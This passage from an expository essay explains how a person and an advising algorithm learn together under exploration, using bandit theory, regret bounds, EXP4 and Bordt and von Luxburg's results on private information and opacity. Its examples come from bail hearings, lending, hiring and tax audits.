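# Joint Decisions by Humans and Learning Algorithms Under Exploration

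## How a person and an algorithm decide and explore together

In a growing number of institutions, an algorithm advises the person who makes the decision. Judges receive a risk score before a bail hearing, hospital doctors receive an alarm when a program predicts a cardiac arrest, and recruiters receive a ranking of applications. Over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such scores in pretrial decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Because the same person and algorithm handle many cases together, the person can learn how far to trust the advice, and whoever maintains the algorithm can refit it as outcomes come in.

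What a person and an algorithm can learn together depends on which options they have tried. A bank that never lends to students will not find out whether they would repay. Exploration means choosing an option partly to learn from its outcome, even though another option is expected to give a better result now. Most of the large mathematical theory of exploration assumes a single learner that chooses the action itself. In a courtroom or a bank, the algorithm advises and a person decides, and each has information that the other lacks.

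### One round: a bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides on what terms an arrested person may go home before trial. The judge mainly chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which does. Before the hearing, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal record to produce three scores, for the risk of missing a court date, of a new crime, and of a new violent crime. It does not use race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources and tolerance for risk, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure, which they studied in a randomized trial, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

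The judge has more information than the algorithm. According to APPR, a US initiative that helps courts use the PSA, a judge typically hears arguments from both lawyers, the arresting officer's report and sometimes the victims, and learns about matters such as the strength of the evidence, family ties, employment, housing, mental health and drug use. The judge does not have to follow the score. In Utah, which also uses the PSA, judges keep their discretion, and the lawyers on both sides see the report and can prepare arguments about it, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*. In the Dane County trial, the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the hearings that included one, usually choosing the more lenient option.

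The judge and the record keeper can later see whether the arrestee returns to court or commits a new crime, but only under the terms the judge set. After a cash bail decision, nobody learns how that arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. The same gap limited the data used to develop the score. The score's developers assembled 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 jurisdictions but, according to APPR, could use only about half of them, because in the rest courts had detained the person or the data were incomplete.

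The PSA is a fixed formula, so the algorithm learns only when somebody refits it. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, argue that this makes less difference than it seems to, because an organization that keeps gathering data to retrain its algorithm is already learning case by case, though in large and infrequent steps.

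### Bandits, policies and regret

Bandit problems take their name from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. A bandit problem is any repeated choice in which the chooser sees the reward of the chosen option and of no other. A news website faces one when it shows a reader a single headline, because it finds out whether the reader clicked on that headline and nothing about the others. Many repeated choices are not bandit problems. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning. By evening the investor knows how every other stock did as well, and so does not need to buy a bad one to learn about it.

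In most real decisions, the best option depends on the case. In a contextual bandit, the chooser sees some information about the case, called the context, before picking an option. The chooser therefore has to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps what a decision maker sees to an action or a recommendation, rather than a single best option. For example, "Require cash bail when the risk score is five or six, otherwise a signature bond" is a policy. An experienced judge's unwritten rule is also a policy, though a much messier one.

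Regret measures how well the learning goes. It is the total reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy in hindsight:

regret after T cases = (expected total reward of the best policy) − (expected total reward of the choices actually made)

If the best policy would have earned 0.80 per case and the learner averaged 0.75 over a thousand cases, the regret is 50. How regret grows matters more than its size. If it grows more slowly than the number of cases, the average loss per case shrinks toward zero, and the learner's performance approaches that of the best policy. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of cases means the learner has settled on a worse policy. Regret is counted from the first case, so it includes losses made while learning. This suits bail and medicine, where the people in the early cases matter as much as those in the later ones.

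Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best policy in the set the learner chooses from. If every policy in that set is poor, a learner can have very low regret and still make bad decisions.

### Why exploration is needed: a lender's mistake

Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. It has little experience with some group of applicants, such as recent immigrants with no credit history, so it approves ten of them as a test. The group's true repayment rate is 80%, so lending to them is profitable, but with only ten borrowers there is about a 12% chance that six or fewer repay. If that happens and the lender trusts the resulting estimate of 60% or less, it stops lending to the group. It then gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate, so it never discovers the error.

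Suppose a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $700, which gives the break-even repayment rate of 70%. If the group's repayment rate is 80%, each loan earns $100 on average, and the lender who has stopped lending to the group forgoes that amount on every later applicant. After a thousand applicants, the loss is $100,000, but it does not appear in the loan book.

Overestimating a group's repayment rate is a mistake that corrects itself. If the group's true rate were 60%, there would still be about a 38% chance that seven or more of the first ten borrowers repaid, and the lender would then keep lending. But defaults would accumulate and pull the estimate down towards the true rate. An estimate that is too low doesn't get corrected, because the lender stops lending to the group and gets no more data. Even a lender with no prejudice who applied this rule to a hundred groups like the first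 one would wrongly exclude about twelve of them.

The risk of wrongly stopping is at least 12%, and it grows if the lender rechecks the estimate after every loan. If seven of the first ten loans are repaid, a default on the eleventh drops the estimate to 64%, low enough to make the lender stop. This possibility alone raises the risk to about 16%.

A greedy rule always picks the option that looks best on present estimates. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show it failing in an even simpler example. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 1/4 on average. A greedy learner tries each once. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its only trial, and the learner never returns to it. The expected loss is therefore at least about 1/16 per round,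 however many rounds there are. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to missing feedback, since the same rule would work well if the learner saw every option's reward in each round.

Greedy rules can sometimes succeed. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that a greedy learner choosing between two options attains the best possible rate of regret when the cases are varied enough. Similarly, a lending model that underrates a whole group will still approve its high-income members, and their repayments may gradually correct the estimate. Having a very large number of options can also help, because some good ones will survive their first trial. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls this "free" exploration.

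In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used records of US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits from 2006 to 2014 to test algorithms that each chose 600 returns a year. The greedy algorithm recovered $43.6 million, as much as any method they tried, while purely random selection recovered $12.7 million. But the IRS also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide, and the greedy algorithm's estimates were off by 16% because it had mostly chosen returns where it expected to find money.

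The lender in the example has none of these advantages. The only relevant fact it knows about the applicants is their group, and it has only two options.

### The standard methods

The simplest remedy is explore-then-commit, in which the learner tries every option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the one that did best. If the lender had committed to approving fifty applicants from the group before judging it, the chance of an estimate below 70% would have fallen from 12% to about 3%. The method is wasteful because it tries poor options as many times as promising ones before committing. A related method, epsilon-greedy, makes a random choice in a small fraction of cases and the greedy choice in the rest. With A options and T cases, the regret of both methods grows at worst roughly like A^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

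Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore more selectively. For each option, the learner computes a range that very probably contains the true average reward, then picks the option whose range has the highest upper end. Six repayments out of ten give an estimate of 60%, but a standard 95% range around it extends past 80%, so a lender using this rule keeps lending. If the true rate is 60%, the top of the range falls below the break-even point after about a hundred loans, and the lending stops. Foster and Rakhlin explain why this works. Either the chosen option is about as good as the top of its range, so little is lost, or its range is wide and trying it narrows the range, which cannot happen many times. With A options and T cases, the bound on regret grows roughly like √(AT). When the number of cases rises a thousandfold, this bound rises about 32-fold, while the bound for explore-then-commit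 rises a hundredfold.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé screener on this principle, using 88,666 applications to a large US firm. When two candidates have equal predictions, it ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its selections, compared with 4.2% for a conventional model that did not explore and 9.4% for the firm's recruiters. In the tax data, however, Henderson and colleagues found that UCB kept selecting very high earners for audit without recovering more money. Predictions for those taxpayers are erratic, possibly because audits do not capture their misreporting well, and UCB could not distinguish this noise from uncertainty that a few more audits would resolve.

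Importance weighting corrects estimates for how the learner selected its cases, and it works with any method that explores at random. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a good score and a random one in ten of those with a poor score. Counting each approved poor-score borrower's repayment ten times gives an estimate that is right on average for all poor-score applicants. More generally, each outcome is divided by the probability with which the learner chose the action that led to it. If the learner had no chance of choosing an action, its outcomes are missing and no later calculation can supply them. When the probability is very small, a few cases get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Henderson and colleagues used such weights in an audit rule that samples riskier tax returns more often. The rule recovered nearly as much as the greedy rule, and its population estimate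 was off by less than 1% on average, but the estimate varied by about 31% from run to run, compared with 9% for the greedy rule.

EXP4 applies this weighting to whole policies. Slivkins sets it out in steps, for a learner that holds a list of N policies, which the literature calls experts:

1. Give every policy a weight, equal at the start.
2. In each case draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and follow its advice, except that with a small probability the learner picks an action completely at random.
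3. Observe the cost of the action taken and divide it by the probability of having taken that action.
4. Charge the result to every policy that would have advised the same action, whether or not the learner drew it.
5. Reduce the weight of each charged policy exponentially in the size of the charge, and go on to the next case.

The fourth step makes the method efficient. Each outcome informs the learner about all the policies that recommend the same action in that case, so it doesn't have to test them one at a time. With K actions, regret grows at most like √(TK log N). Going from a thousand policies to a million multiplies this bound by only 1.4. But the learner must be able to work out what every policy on its list would have advised and how likely it was to take the action it took, which a program can do when it makes the decisions itself.

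### Four settings compared

Courts, lenders, employers and tax agencies divide decisions between people and algorithms in different ways. The table below follows Ben-Michael and colleagues and APPR for pretrial release, Li and colleagues for interviews, and Henderson and colleagues for audits. For credit, it assumes a lender whose loan officers may overrule the score, although many lenders let software decide routine applications alone.

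| | Pretrial release | Consumer credit | Interview screening | Tax audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Score and recommendation, then hearing, then the judge's decision | Credit score, then the loan officer's review | Ranking of applications, then the recruiter's choice | Risk score for each return, then selection, then the examiner's audit |
| Final authority | Judge | Lender, through the loan officer | Recruiter for the interview, hiring team for the offer | Tax agency |
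| What the machine adds | Patterns from hundreds of thousands of past cases | Repayment records of many earlier borrowers | Outcomes of many earlier applications | Comparison of a return's entries with past research audits |
| What the person adds | Evidence, lawyers' arguments, family, housing, health | Conversation with the applicant, extra documents | Very little: the school's name, details that the software leaves uncoded | The taxpayer's records and answers, once an audit has begun |
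| Outcomes that become visible | Court appearance and new crimes, under the terms set | Repayment, for approved loans | Offers and hires, for those interviewed | Corrections to the tax owed, for audited returns |
| Typical delay | Months, until the case ends | Months to years | Weeks for a hire, years for job performance | About a year |

In all four cases, the decision determines which outcomes anyone will see, a problem known as selective labels, though its scale varies. The firm that Li and colleagues studied rejects 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and nine out of ten interviews there do not lead to a hire. The firm therefore has no outcomes for almost all of its applicants, and the outcomes it does have come from people its own recruiters liked.

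The person's private information varies even more. A judge listens to two lawyers and sees the defendant, while the recruiters in the hiring study never meet the applicants and work from the same online form as the software. An algorithm's designers can therefore reconstruct most of what those recruiters knew, but very little of what the judge knew.

The delay between a decision and its result gets less attention than it should. In the textbook setting, the learner receives each reward before the next case arrives. In much of real auditing, results come later, as they did in Henderson and colleagues' replay, where the algorithm choosing returns in 2008 could use results only from 2006. A lender may approve thousands of loans on a mistaken estimate before it sees the first default.

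Tax auditing, unlike most of the others, regularly sets aside some audits for exploration. Each year the IRS examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns almost line by line, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to train the risk score that guides its ordinary audits. Critics object that this burdens honest taxpayers, and the sample has been shrinking. The Dane County experiment took more care not to disturb decisions. Its researchers randomized which hearings came with a PSA report and left every release decision to the judge. This design can show how the advice affects the judge's choices, but it does not guarantee that anyone will try an option the judge would have avoided.

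### What a single learner has that the pair lacks

Bordt and von Luxburg modeled the courtroom sequence as a two-player bandit problem. In each round the machine receives a context x and sends a recommendation r, which may be a suggested action, a score, an alert or a highlighted image. The human sees r and a private context z, and chooses an action a. Both then observe the action and its reward, and the model gives both the goal of maximizing that reward. If the machine's policy is f and the human's is g, their joint policy chooses the action g(f(x), z). The pair's regret is the difference between the reward they obtained and the reward that the best combination of f and g would have obtained.

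In this model, the algorithm makes a recommendation, and a person uses it to choose an action by their own rule. A good recommendation is one that leads that particular person to a good action. Frequent early alarms may improve the decisions of a doctor who checks the patient each time but worsen those of a doctor who treats every alarm as real. The person's rule can also change over time. Bordt and von Luxburg write that doctors working with cardiac arrest alarms reported learning over time how to interpret the alerts. An algorithm tuned to how these doctors reacted in the first month may no longer suit them by the twelfth.

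The machine does not know what the human would have done on a different recommendation, and the human does not know which recommendations the machine rejected. Bordt and von Luxburg call this opacity. It prevents EXP4 from carrying out its fourth step, dividing the loss among its policies, because the machine cannot tell what action each policy would have led to.

The person's choices can also bias what the algorithm learns from exploration. For example, a lending program might recommend approval for a random 100 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, to find out how often such applicants repay. The loan officer finds most of these recommendations odd and approves only the 20 of the 100 who explain their finances best, and 18 of them repay. The program selected one applicant in ten, but only one in fifty was approved. If the records are good, it is easy to correct the weights for this, so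 that the 20 loans represent all 1,000 applicants. The estimated repayment rate is then 90%, though the group's true rate may be 60%. Weighting by the overall approval rate corrects for how many applicants the officer approved but not for how the officer chose them, because the reasons came up in conversations that nobody recorded. Li and colleagues could defend such a correction for résumé screening because their recruiters knew so little beyond the form. The same defence would be hard to make for a bail hearing, where the judge can learn much that is not in the file.

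Having two decision makers does not by itself worsen the regret guarantee. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if the human and the machine saw the same information and knew each other's policies, their regret could be as low as √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of policies on each side. A single learner running EXP4 with access to all the information and both sets of policies gets the same guarantee.

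## Why private information and opacity slow joint learning

If either of those two conditions fails, the machine may have to test its policies one at a time, as a gambler tests slot machines. Bordt and von Luxburg proved this for a worst case. How far the result applies to courts, banks and hospitals depends on its assumptions, and later research has relaxed some of them.

### The model in detail

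In a hospital, the machine's context x might be a patient's electronic record, and the human's context z might be the patient's appearance and answers at the bedside. The human chooses among K actions, and the reward y is a number between 0 and 1. The machine has N₁ policies and the human has N₂, so there are N₁ × N₂ pairs, each giving a joint policy g(f(x), z). Each round's contexts and rewards are a fresh draw from the same unknown distribution, so the best pair does not change. "The human" can also stand for all the doctors who work with a program and learn from one another how to read its alerts.

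The two sides may agree on how they will learn, but only before they know the distribution or the policies. Bordt and von Luxburg look for the minimax regret, the lowest regret that any such agreement can guarantee on the hardest problem with N₁ and N₂ policies.

### Private information and opacity

Private information is about the case, while opacity is about the other side's policies. In the model, there is no private information if x and z are the same in every round, and no opacity if each side's learning method can use the other side's full list of policies.

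Private information and opacity can each occur without the other. Suppose a doctor tells a program's designers, "I treat whenever the alarm sounds and the patient looks pale." The designers can build this rule into the program, so there is no opacity, but the program has no data on who looks pale. Now suppose the doctor and the program both see only the same X-ray. There is no private information, but there is opacity, because nobody can predict how the doctor would react if the program highlighted a different part of the image.

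In both examples, the program cannot infer which action a different recommendation would have led to. This is the only thing that matters for learning, so private information and opacity slow learning equally. A hospital can reduce private information by recording more about each patient, and it can reduce opacity by studying how its doctors use the program.

### Two benchmarks

Bordt and von Luxburg's Proposition 1 gives the guarantee of √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) for a human and machine without private information or opacity. Its proof describes two ways to achieve it. In the first, the human ignores the machine and runs EXP4 on all the pairs. In the second, the machine picks each recommendation with a probability equal to the total weight of the pairs that would send it. The human then picks an action according to the weights of the pairs that fit that recommendation, so each action is chosen with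 the same probability as under EXP4.

This benchmark can be improved only slightly. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) showed that when an adversary sets the rewards, the best possible rate for a single learner with N policies is √(TK log(N/K)). For two actions and a million policies, this is only about 3% below EXP4's rate.

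With the method in Proposition 2, regret grows at most like √(TN₁N₂), even under both private information and opacity. Each side numbers its own policies, and the two agree beforehand on a bandit method that treats every pair of policies as one slot machine. Because the method is deterministic and both sides see every reward, each can calculate which pair comes next without communicating.

The number of policies is inside a logarithm in Proposition 1 but not in Proposition 2, where each outcome provides evidence about only one pair. Multiplying the number of pairs by a thousand therefore multiplies that proposition's regret bound by about 32. Bordt and von Luxburg asked whether the two sides could improve on this bound, and in particular whether N₁ and N₂ could both appear inside a logarithm again.

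### Testing policies one by one

Their Theorem 3 shows that regret must grow with N₁ in the worst case. Even with only two actions and a human who follows one fixed rule and has nothing to learn, the regret can be at least c√(TN₁) for some positive constant c.

For example, suppose a hospital program scans a patient's record before a doctor decides whether to start antibiotics at once. The program can highlight one of four items: temperature, blood pressure, white-cell count or age. The doctor always examines the patient with the highlighted item in mind and then decides. Two days later, a laboratory culture shows whether the patient needed antibiotics. The program has four policies, one for each item, and each policy always highlights its own item. The table lists whether the doctor's decision would have been right under each policy and marks the result that the program receives.

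| Patient | Temperature | Blood pressure | White-cell count | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right (seen) | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right (seen) | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right (seen) | right |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong (seen) |

After four patients, the program has one result for each policy, and the other twelve cells are empty. The culture reveals what patient 1 needed, but it does not fill in those cells. The program still cannot infer what the doctor would have decided with blood pressure highlighted, because that depends on what the doctor would have noticed at the bedside. This difficulty is separate from the problem of selective labels, since it remains even when everyone learns afterwards which action was right.

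Suppose that highlighting the white-cell count leads to the right decision for 75% of patients, and highlighting anything else for 70%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), telling these rates apart takes about 1,250 patients per item, or 5,000 for the four items. A thousand ways of presenting the record would require more than a million patients. If the program could fill in every row of the table, each patient would test all the policies at once, and about 3,800 patients would be enough for a thousand policies. This number is higher than 1,250 only because some of the thousand policies will look good by luck.

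The proof of Theorem 3 uses a larger version of this table. Machine policy i always sends recommendation i. The human's private context z is a row of N₁ zeros and ones, one for each recommendation. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0, and action 2 always gives a reward of 1. When the human receives recommendation i, they take action 2 if entry i is a one and action 1 if it is a zero, so the reward equals entry i. The machine observes this reward but not the rewards that the other recommendations would have produced. It therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with N₁ options, and no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(TN₁) on all such problems.

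A variant of the proof uses opacity alone. Both sides see the same context, a number between 1 and M. The human's rule includes a list, hidden from the machine, that assigns a row of zeros and ones to each number, and the human looks up the recommended entry in that row. If M is large enough, almost no number comes up twice, so what the machine learns about one row is useless later. If the entries in the list are random, the machine is in the same position as when the rows were the human's private information.

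### What the bounds amount to in numbers

With 100,000 cases, two actions, and a thousand policies on each side, the regret cannot exceed 100,000, because each case adds at most 1.

| Situation | Bound on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information and known policies | at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) | about 2,350 |
| Private information or opacity, with a human who follows one rule | at least c√(TN₁) | 10,000 × c |
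| Private information and opacity, trying every pair | at most a constant × √(TN₁N₂) | about 316,000 × the constant |

The bound for trying every pair is useless here. The constant in Bordt and von Luxburg's proof is 25, but even with a constant of 1 the bound would be three times the largest possible loss. There are a million pairs and only 100,000 cases, so the two sides could not try each pair even once.

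Bordt and von Luxburg do not give a value for c, but a closely related problem gives a rough idea of its size. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied a learner who has N policies but can see the advice of only M of them in each case. For M = 1, the proof of the lower bound gives a constant of 1/32. If c were also 1/32, the lower bound in the table would be about 310, far below the benchmark of 2,350, and the theorem would not prove that private information or opacity makes the pair worse off at these numbers. It would prove this only if each side had more than about 94,000 policies.

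The theorem is more informative about growth. Doubling the number of machine policies raises the benchmark by about 2.5% but the lower bound by 41%.

Kale also provides a method for this problem, which a machine could use to advise a human who follows a fixed rule. With a thousand policies over the same 100,000 cases, its regret is at most about 37,000 if the machine finds out only what its chosen policy leads to. The bound would fall to about 5,300 if the machine could find out in each case which action the human would have taken under a hundred of its policies, and to about 1,700 if it could find this out for all thousand. So even partial knowledge of the human's reactions helps. A hospital could collect some by asking doctors what they would have done after a different alert, although their answers might be wrong.

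### How much depends on the worst case

The proof uses problems in which the machine cannot predict the human's response to one recommendation from their response to another. Real recommendations are usually related. For example, a judge who requires cash bail at a risk score of four will probably also require it at five.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculated how much a pattern of this kind can help. In their model, the human has some level of confidence that the answer is yes, the program reports its own confidence, and the human has to learn which combinations justify acting. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of program confidence, the regret can be at least of order √(HBT), because the human may have to learn about each combination separately. If the chance of a yes never falls when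 either confidence rises, a condition they call perfect alignment, the human needs only one cutoff for each level of their own confidence. A simple algorithm then achieves regret of order √(HT log T), however many levels the program reports.

The proven gain is large only if the program reports its confidence on a fine scale. With four levels of human confidence, ten levels of program confidence and 100,000 cases, the two expressions are about 2,000 and 2,150, ignoring constants, so there is no gain. With a hundred levels of program confidence, they are about 6,300 and 2,150.

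Corvelo Benz and colleagues then replayed data from two experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game with a program's help. In the other, 471 people did tasks such as spotting sarcasm or recognizing a US city from a photograph. Alignment was imperfect, yet algorithms that assumed the pattern had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where the pattern was too weak. This is good evidence that the worst case can be too pessimistic, but only the algorithms learned in these replays, and they saw the correct answer after every decision. The experiments also did not test whether a machine could learn faster how to advise a person.

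### Players who reason perfectly and want the same thing

Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge that no judge or doctor could carry out EXP4's calculations. Their upper bounds assume two players with unlimited memory and computing power. People with ordinary abilities will in general do no better, so the benchmark of 2,350 is optimistic for any real pair.

The lower bound, however, relies on a human who behaves rather foolishly. In the proof with private information, action 2 always gives a higher reward, and an attentive person would soon choose it every time. The theorem excludes this by requiring the human to follow a single rule, so it describes a machine learning to advise someone who does not adapt.

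A person who reasons well is easier to advise. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that selects which facts to show to someone who draws all the right conclusions from them. The best selection for a person with no private information also gives the best worst-case guarantee when the person may know more than the algorithm, because extra information cannot harm someone who uses it correctly. The result assumes that the algorithm's designer already knows how the person will reason, so nobody has to learn anything. Compared with Theorem 3, it suggests that private information does little damage unless the machine cannot predict what the person will do with it.

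The model also gives both sides the same reward. According to *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024), a leader and a follower who share goals and are both learning face essentially a known bandit problem called corralling, in which a master algorithm chooses among other algorithms that are still learning. Conflicting goals cause additional losses, which Theorem 3 does not include.

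### Short lists of policies

Each side in the model has a finite list of policies, but most prediction programs have adjustable numerical settings and so an unlimited number of policies. This is manageable for a single learner, because a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies can often be extended to infinite families. That extension does not work for a bound that grows with √N₁, and the machine cannot try every policy once there are more policies than cases.

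Developers usually avoid the problem by using historical data to pick a few candidate programs and then testing how well doctors or judges perform with each. With five candidates and 100,000 cases, √(TN₁) is only about 700, so testing them one by one adds little regret. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this practice is close to the best available when nothing is known about how people will respond. But the regret is measured against the best of the five candidates, all of which may be poor.

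When a court adopts a single risk score, the machine has no other advice to try, so the court will not discover whether its judges would have decided better with a different score or with a warning instead. Bordt and von Luxburg call relying on one score a very strong assumption about what kind of advice works. They think designers should compare several plausible forms of advice and allow for the time people need to learn to use them.

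### Signalling through actions

Each side sees some of what the other does, so the two could agree on a code. A doctor might deliberately make an odd choice to signal the program to switch to its third policy. Theorem 3 rules out such codes by fixing the human's rule. In a supplement, Bordt and von Luxburg describe a harder version of their problem in which the human may act freely. In each round, one random draw decides which action yields a reward and another decides which recommendation each machine policy sends, so the human cannot work out which policy to credit. They write that they are convinced the lower bound still holds, but they do not give a full proof.

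In a related model, a code does improve the regret bounds that researchers can prove. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of moves. A human who knows what they want in the current round acts first, and an assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference behind it. For example, the human puts a pan on the stove and a kitchen robot has to guess which ingredient to fetch. The paper's algorithms have regret of order T^(3/4) without a code and √T with a code agreed in advance. For 100,000 rounds, these come to about 5,600 and 320, ignoring constants.

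In this scheme, the human's algorithm plans for both sides and rarely revises the plan. After a revision, the human encodes the assistant's new policy in a series of actions. The assistant decodes them with the agreed table, so it does not have to rediscover the policy by trial and error.

Even without the code, the assistant can learn separately how best to respond to each of the human's actions, instead of testing whole policies one by one. The regret bound therefore depends on the numbers of actions and not on the number of policies, which is ten billion when each side has ten actions. The problems behind Theorem 3 do not break up into smaller ones like this.

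In these results, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure regret against 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, because they prove that no efficient algorithm can do better unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. They also assume that only the human has private information and that the sequence of the human's preferences is fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose those preferences in response to earlier rounds, regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With three possible preferences and only two signals, for example, it would be at least a sixth of the number of rounds.

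Bordt and von Luxburg consider it implausible that a doctor and a program would use elaborate codes, which seems right. A control that let the doctor choose the program's policy directly would serve the same purpose. Their P2-EXP4 algorithm is based on this idea.

### Yes-or-no recommendations and Conjecture 7

In the proof of Theorem 3, the machine has as many possible recommendations as policies. Many real systems have only two, such as granting or refusing a loan. If the human's rule is also fixed, the machine can learn quickly despite private information and opacity by treating the recommendation as its action. Each outcome is then evidence about every policy that would have made the same recommendation, and the regret is at most √(4T ln N₁), or about 1,660 with a thousand policies and 100,000 cases.

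A loan officer who reviews such recommendations usually learns over time when to override them. Bordt and von Luxburg suspect that this learning brings the difficulty back. They conjecture (Conjecture 7) that with two recommendations, two actions and the same number of policies on each side, the regret can be at least c√(TN₁ ln N₁) for some positive constant c. With the numbers used above, this bound is about 26,000 × c.

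In the proposed worst case, one action, chosen at random each round, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One pair of machine and human policies averages slightly more than 0.5, and every other pair averages exactly 0.5. Suppose the best pair averages 0.6. If the machine uses its best policy while the human is still choosing at random among a thousand policies, the average reward is 0.5001, and it would take roughly 200 million rounds to distinguish this from 0.5. The signal gets stronger as the human gets closer to the right policy, but the human has the same difficulty finding it, so neither side gets clear evidence that it has found its best policy until the other has nearly found its own.

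The argument is persuasive about the first rounds, but it is not a proof, because it does not rule out a cleverer way for the two sides to coordinate their search. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues still listed the case where both sides have private information as an open question in their own model. If the conjecture is true, limiting a program to yes-or-no advice will not by itself make joint learning fast. An organization would also need a short list of machine policies, or some restriction on how the two sides' policies interact, such as policy space independence.

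## Rules that let person and machine learn at the same time

Bordt and von Luxburg prove regret bounds for two arrangements that make joint learning easier. In one, the person chooses which of several programs gives the advice, so the machine has nothing to learn. In the other, the organization keeps the person's and the machine's choices from affecting each other, so each can learn separately.

### Letting the person choose the program

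Suppose a hospital has several programs that could advise its doctors. The method P2-EXP4 (short for Player 2-EXP4, where Player 2 is the human) keeps one weight for every pair made up of a program and a human rule for acting on its advice. The weights start equal, and each case then has five steps:

1. The human draws a program at random, with a probability equal to the total weight of its pairs, and tells the machine to use it.
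2. The machine runs that program on its own data and sends the recommendation.
3. The human works out what each of their rules would do, given the recommendation and their private information, and draws an action in proportion to the weights of the chosen program's pairs.
4. Both sides see the reward. The human takes the loss, which is 1 minus the reward, and divides it by the probability of having drawn that program and then that action.
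5. The human charges the result to every pair that contains the chosen program and a rule that would have led to the same action, and lowers the weights of those pairs as in EXP4.

For example, a doctor has two alarm programs, A and B, and two possible rules: treat whenever the alarm sounds, or treat only if the patient also looks pale. Each of the four program-rule pairs has a weight of 1/4. The doctor draws program A, its alarm sounds, and the patient has a healthy color. The rules disagree, and the doctor's draw selects treatment, which turns out to be a mistake with a reward of 0. The doctor had a 1/2 chance of drawing A and then a 1/2 chance of treating, so the doctor divides the loss of 1 by 1/4 and assigns a loss of 4 to the pair of A and the first rule. If the patient had looked pale, both rules would have led to treatment, and the doctor would have assigned a loss of 2 to each of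 A's pairs. Either way, the case provides no evidence about program B, because the doctor does not know whether B's alarm would have sounded.

The proof treats "give the drug on A's advice" and "give the drug on B's advice" as different actions. With K real actions and N₁ programs, there are KN₁ of these combined actions, and P2-EXP4 makes exactly the updates that EXP4 would make on them. Replacing K with KN₁ in EXP4's guarantee gives a regret of at most

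√(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)).

The bound grows much faster with the number of programs, N₁, than with the number of human rules, N₂, because N₂ appears only inside the logarithm, while N₁ also appears outside it. With 100,000 cases, two actions, a thousand programs and a thousand human rules, the bound is about 74,300, or 0.74 per case, where the maximum loss is 1. No method can avoid this growth in the worst case, since the lower bound for a machine advising through private information or opacity also grows with √N₁. With only five programs, the bound is about 4,100, and increasing the doctor's possible rules from a thousand to a million raises it only to about 5,600.

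The method therefore suits cases where there are few programs and a person has many ways of using them. Bordt and von Luxburg compare it to the usual practice of testing a few candidate models with doctors. As in P2-EXP4, the doctors use the programs one at a time and have to find out for themselves how to interpret each one.

Unlike a conventional trial, which keeps the shares of patients constant and picks a winner at the end, P2-EXP4 moves patients toward the better programs as results come in. It also weights each pair of a program and a way of reading it. If a program works well only for doctors who read it in one particular way, that pair keeps its weight while the program's other pairs lose theirs. A short trial with doctors who are new to the program might reject it. In P2-EXP4, the draw of a program in the first step depends only on earlier cases. If doctors picked the program after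 meeting the patient, they might save a favorite for the easy patients, and the comparison would mislead them.

A manager could also choose the program for everyone. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (2021) analyzes a leader who picks an option and several followers who see it and respond, while all of them are learning. The leader uses an upper confidence bound but widens the range around each option's estimate to allow for followers who have not yet learned to respond to it. A manager following this rule would thus keep treating an unfamiliar program as potentially good for longer. With A options for the leader and B actions for each follower, regret over T rounds grows at most like √(ABT log T), so a long list of programs again makes the bound large.

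### When each side can learn separately

The number of programs can go inside the logarithm if the two sides' choices do not interact. Let Y(f, g) be the average reward when the machine uses policy f and the human uses policy g. Policy space independence means that, for any machine policies f₁ and f₂ and any human policies g₁ and g₂,

Y(f₁, g₁) − Y(f₂, g₁) = Y(f₁, g₂) − Y(f₂, g₂).

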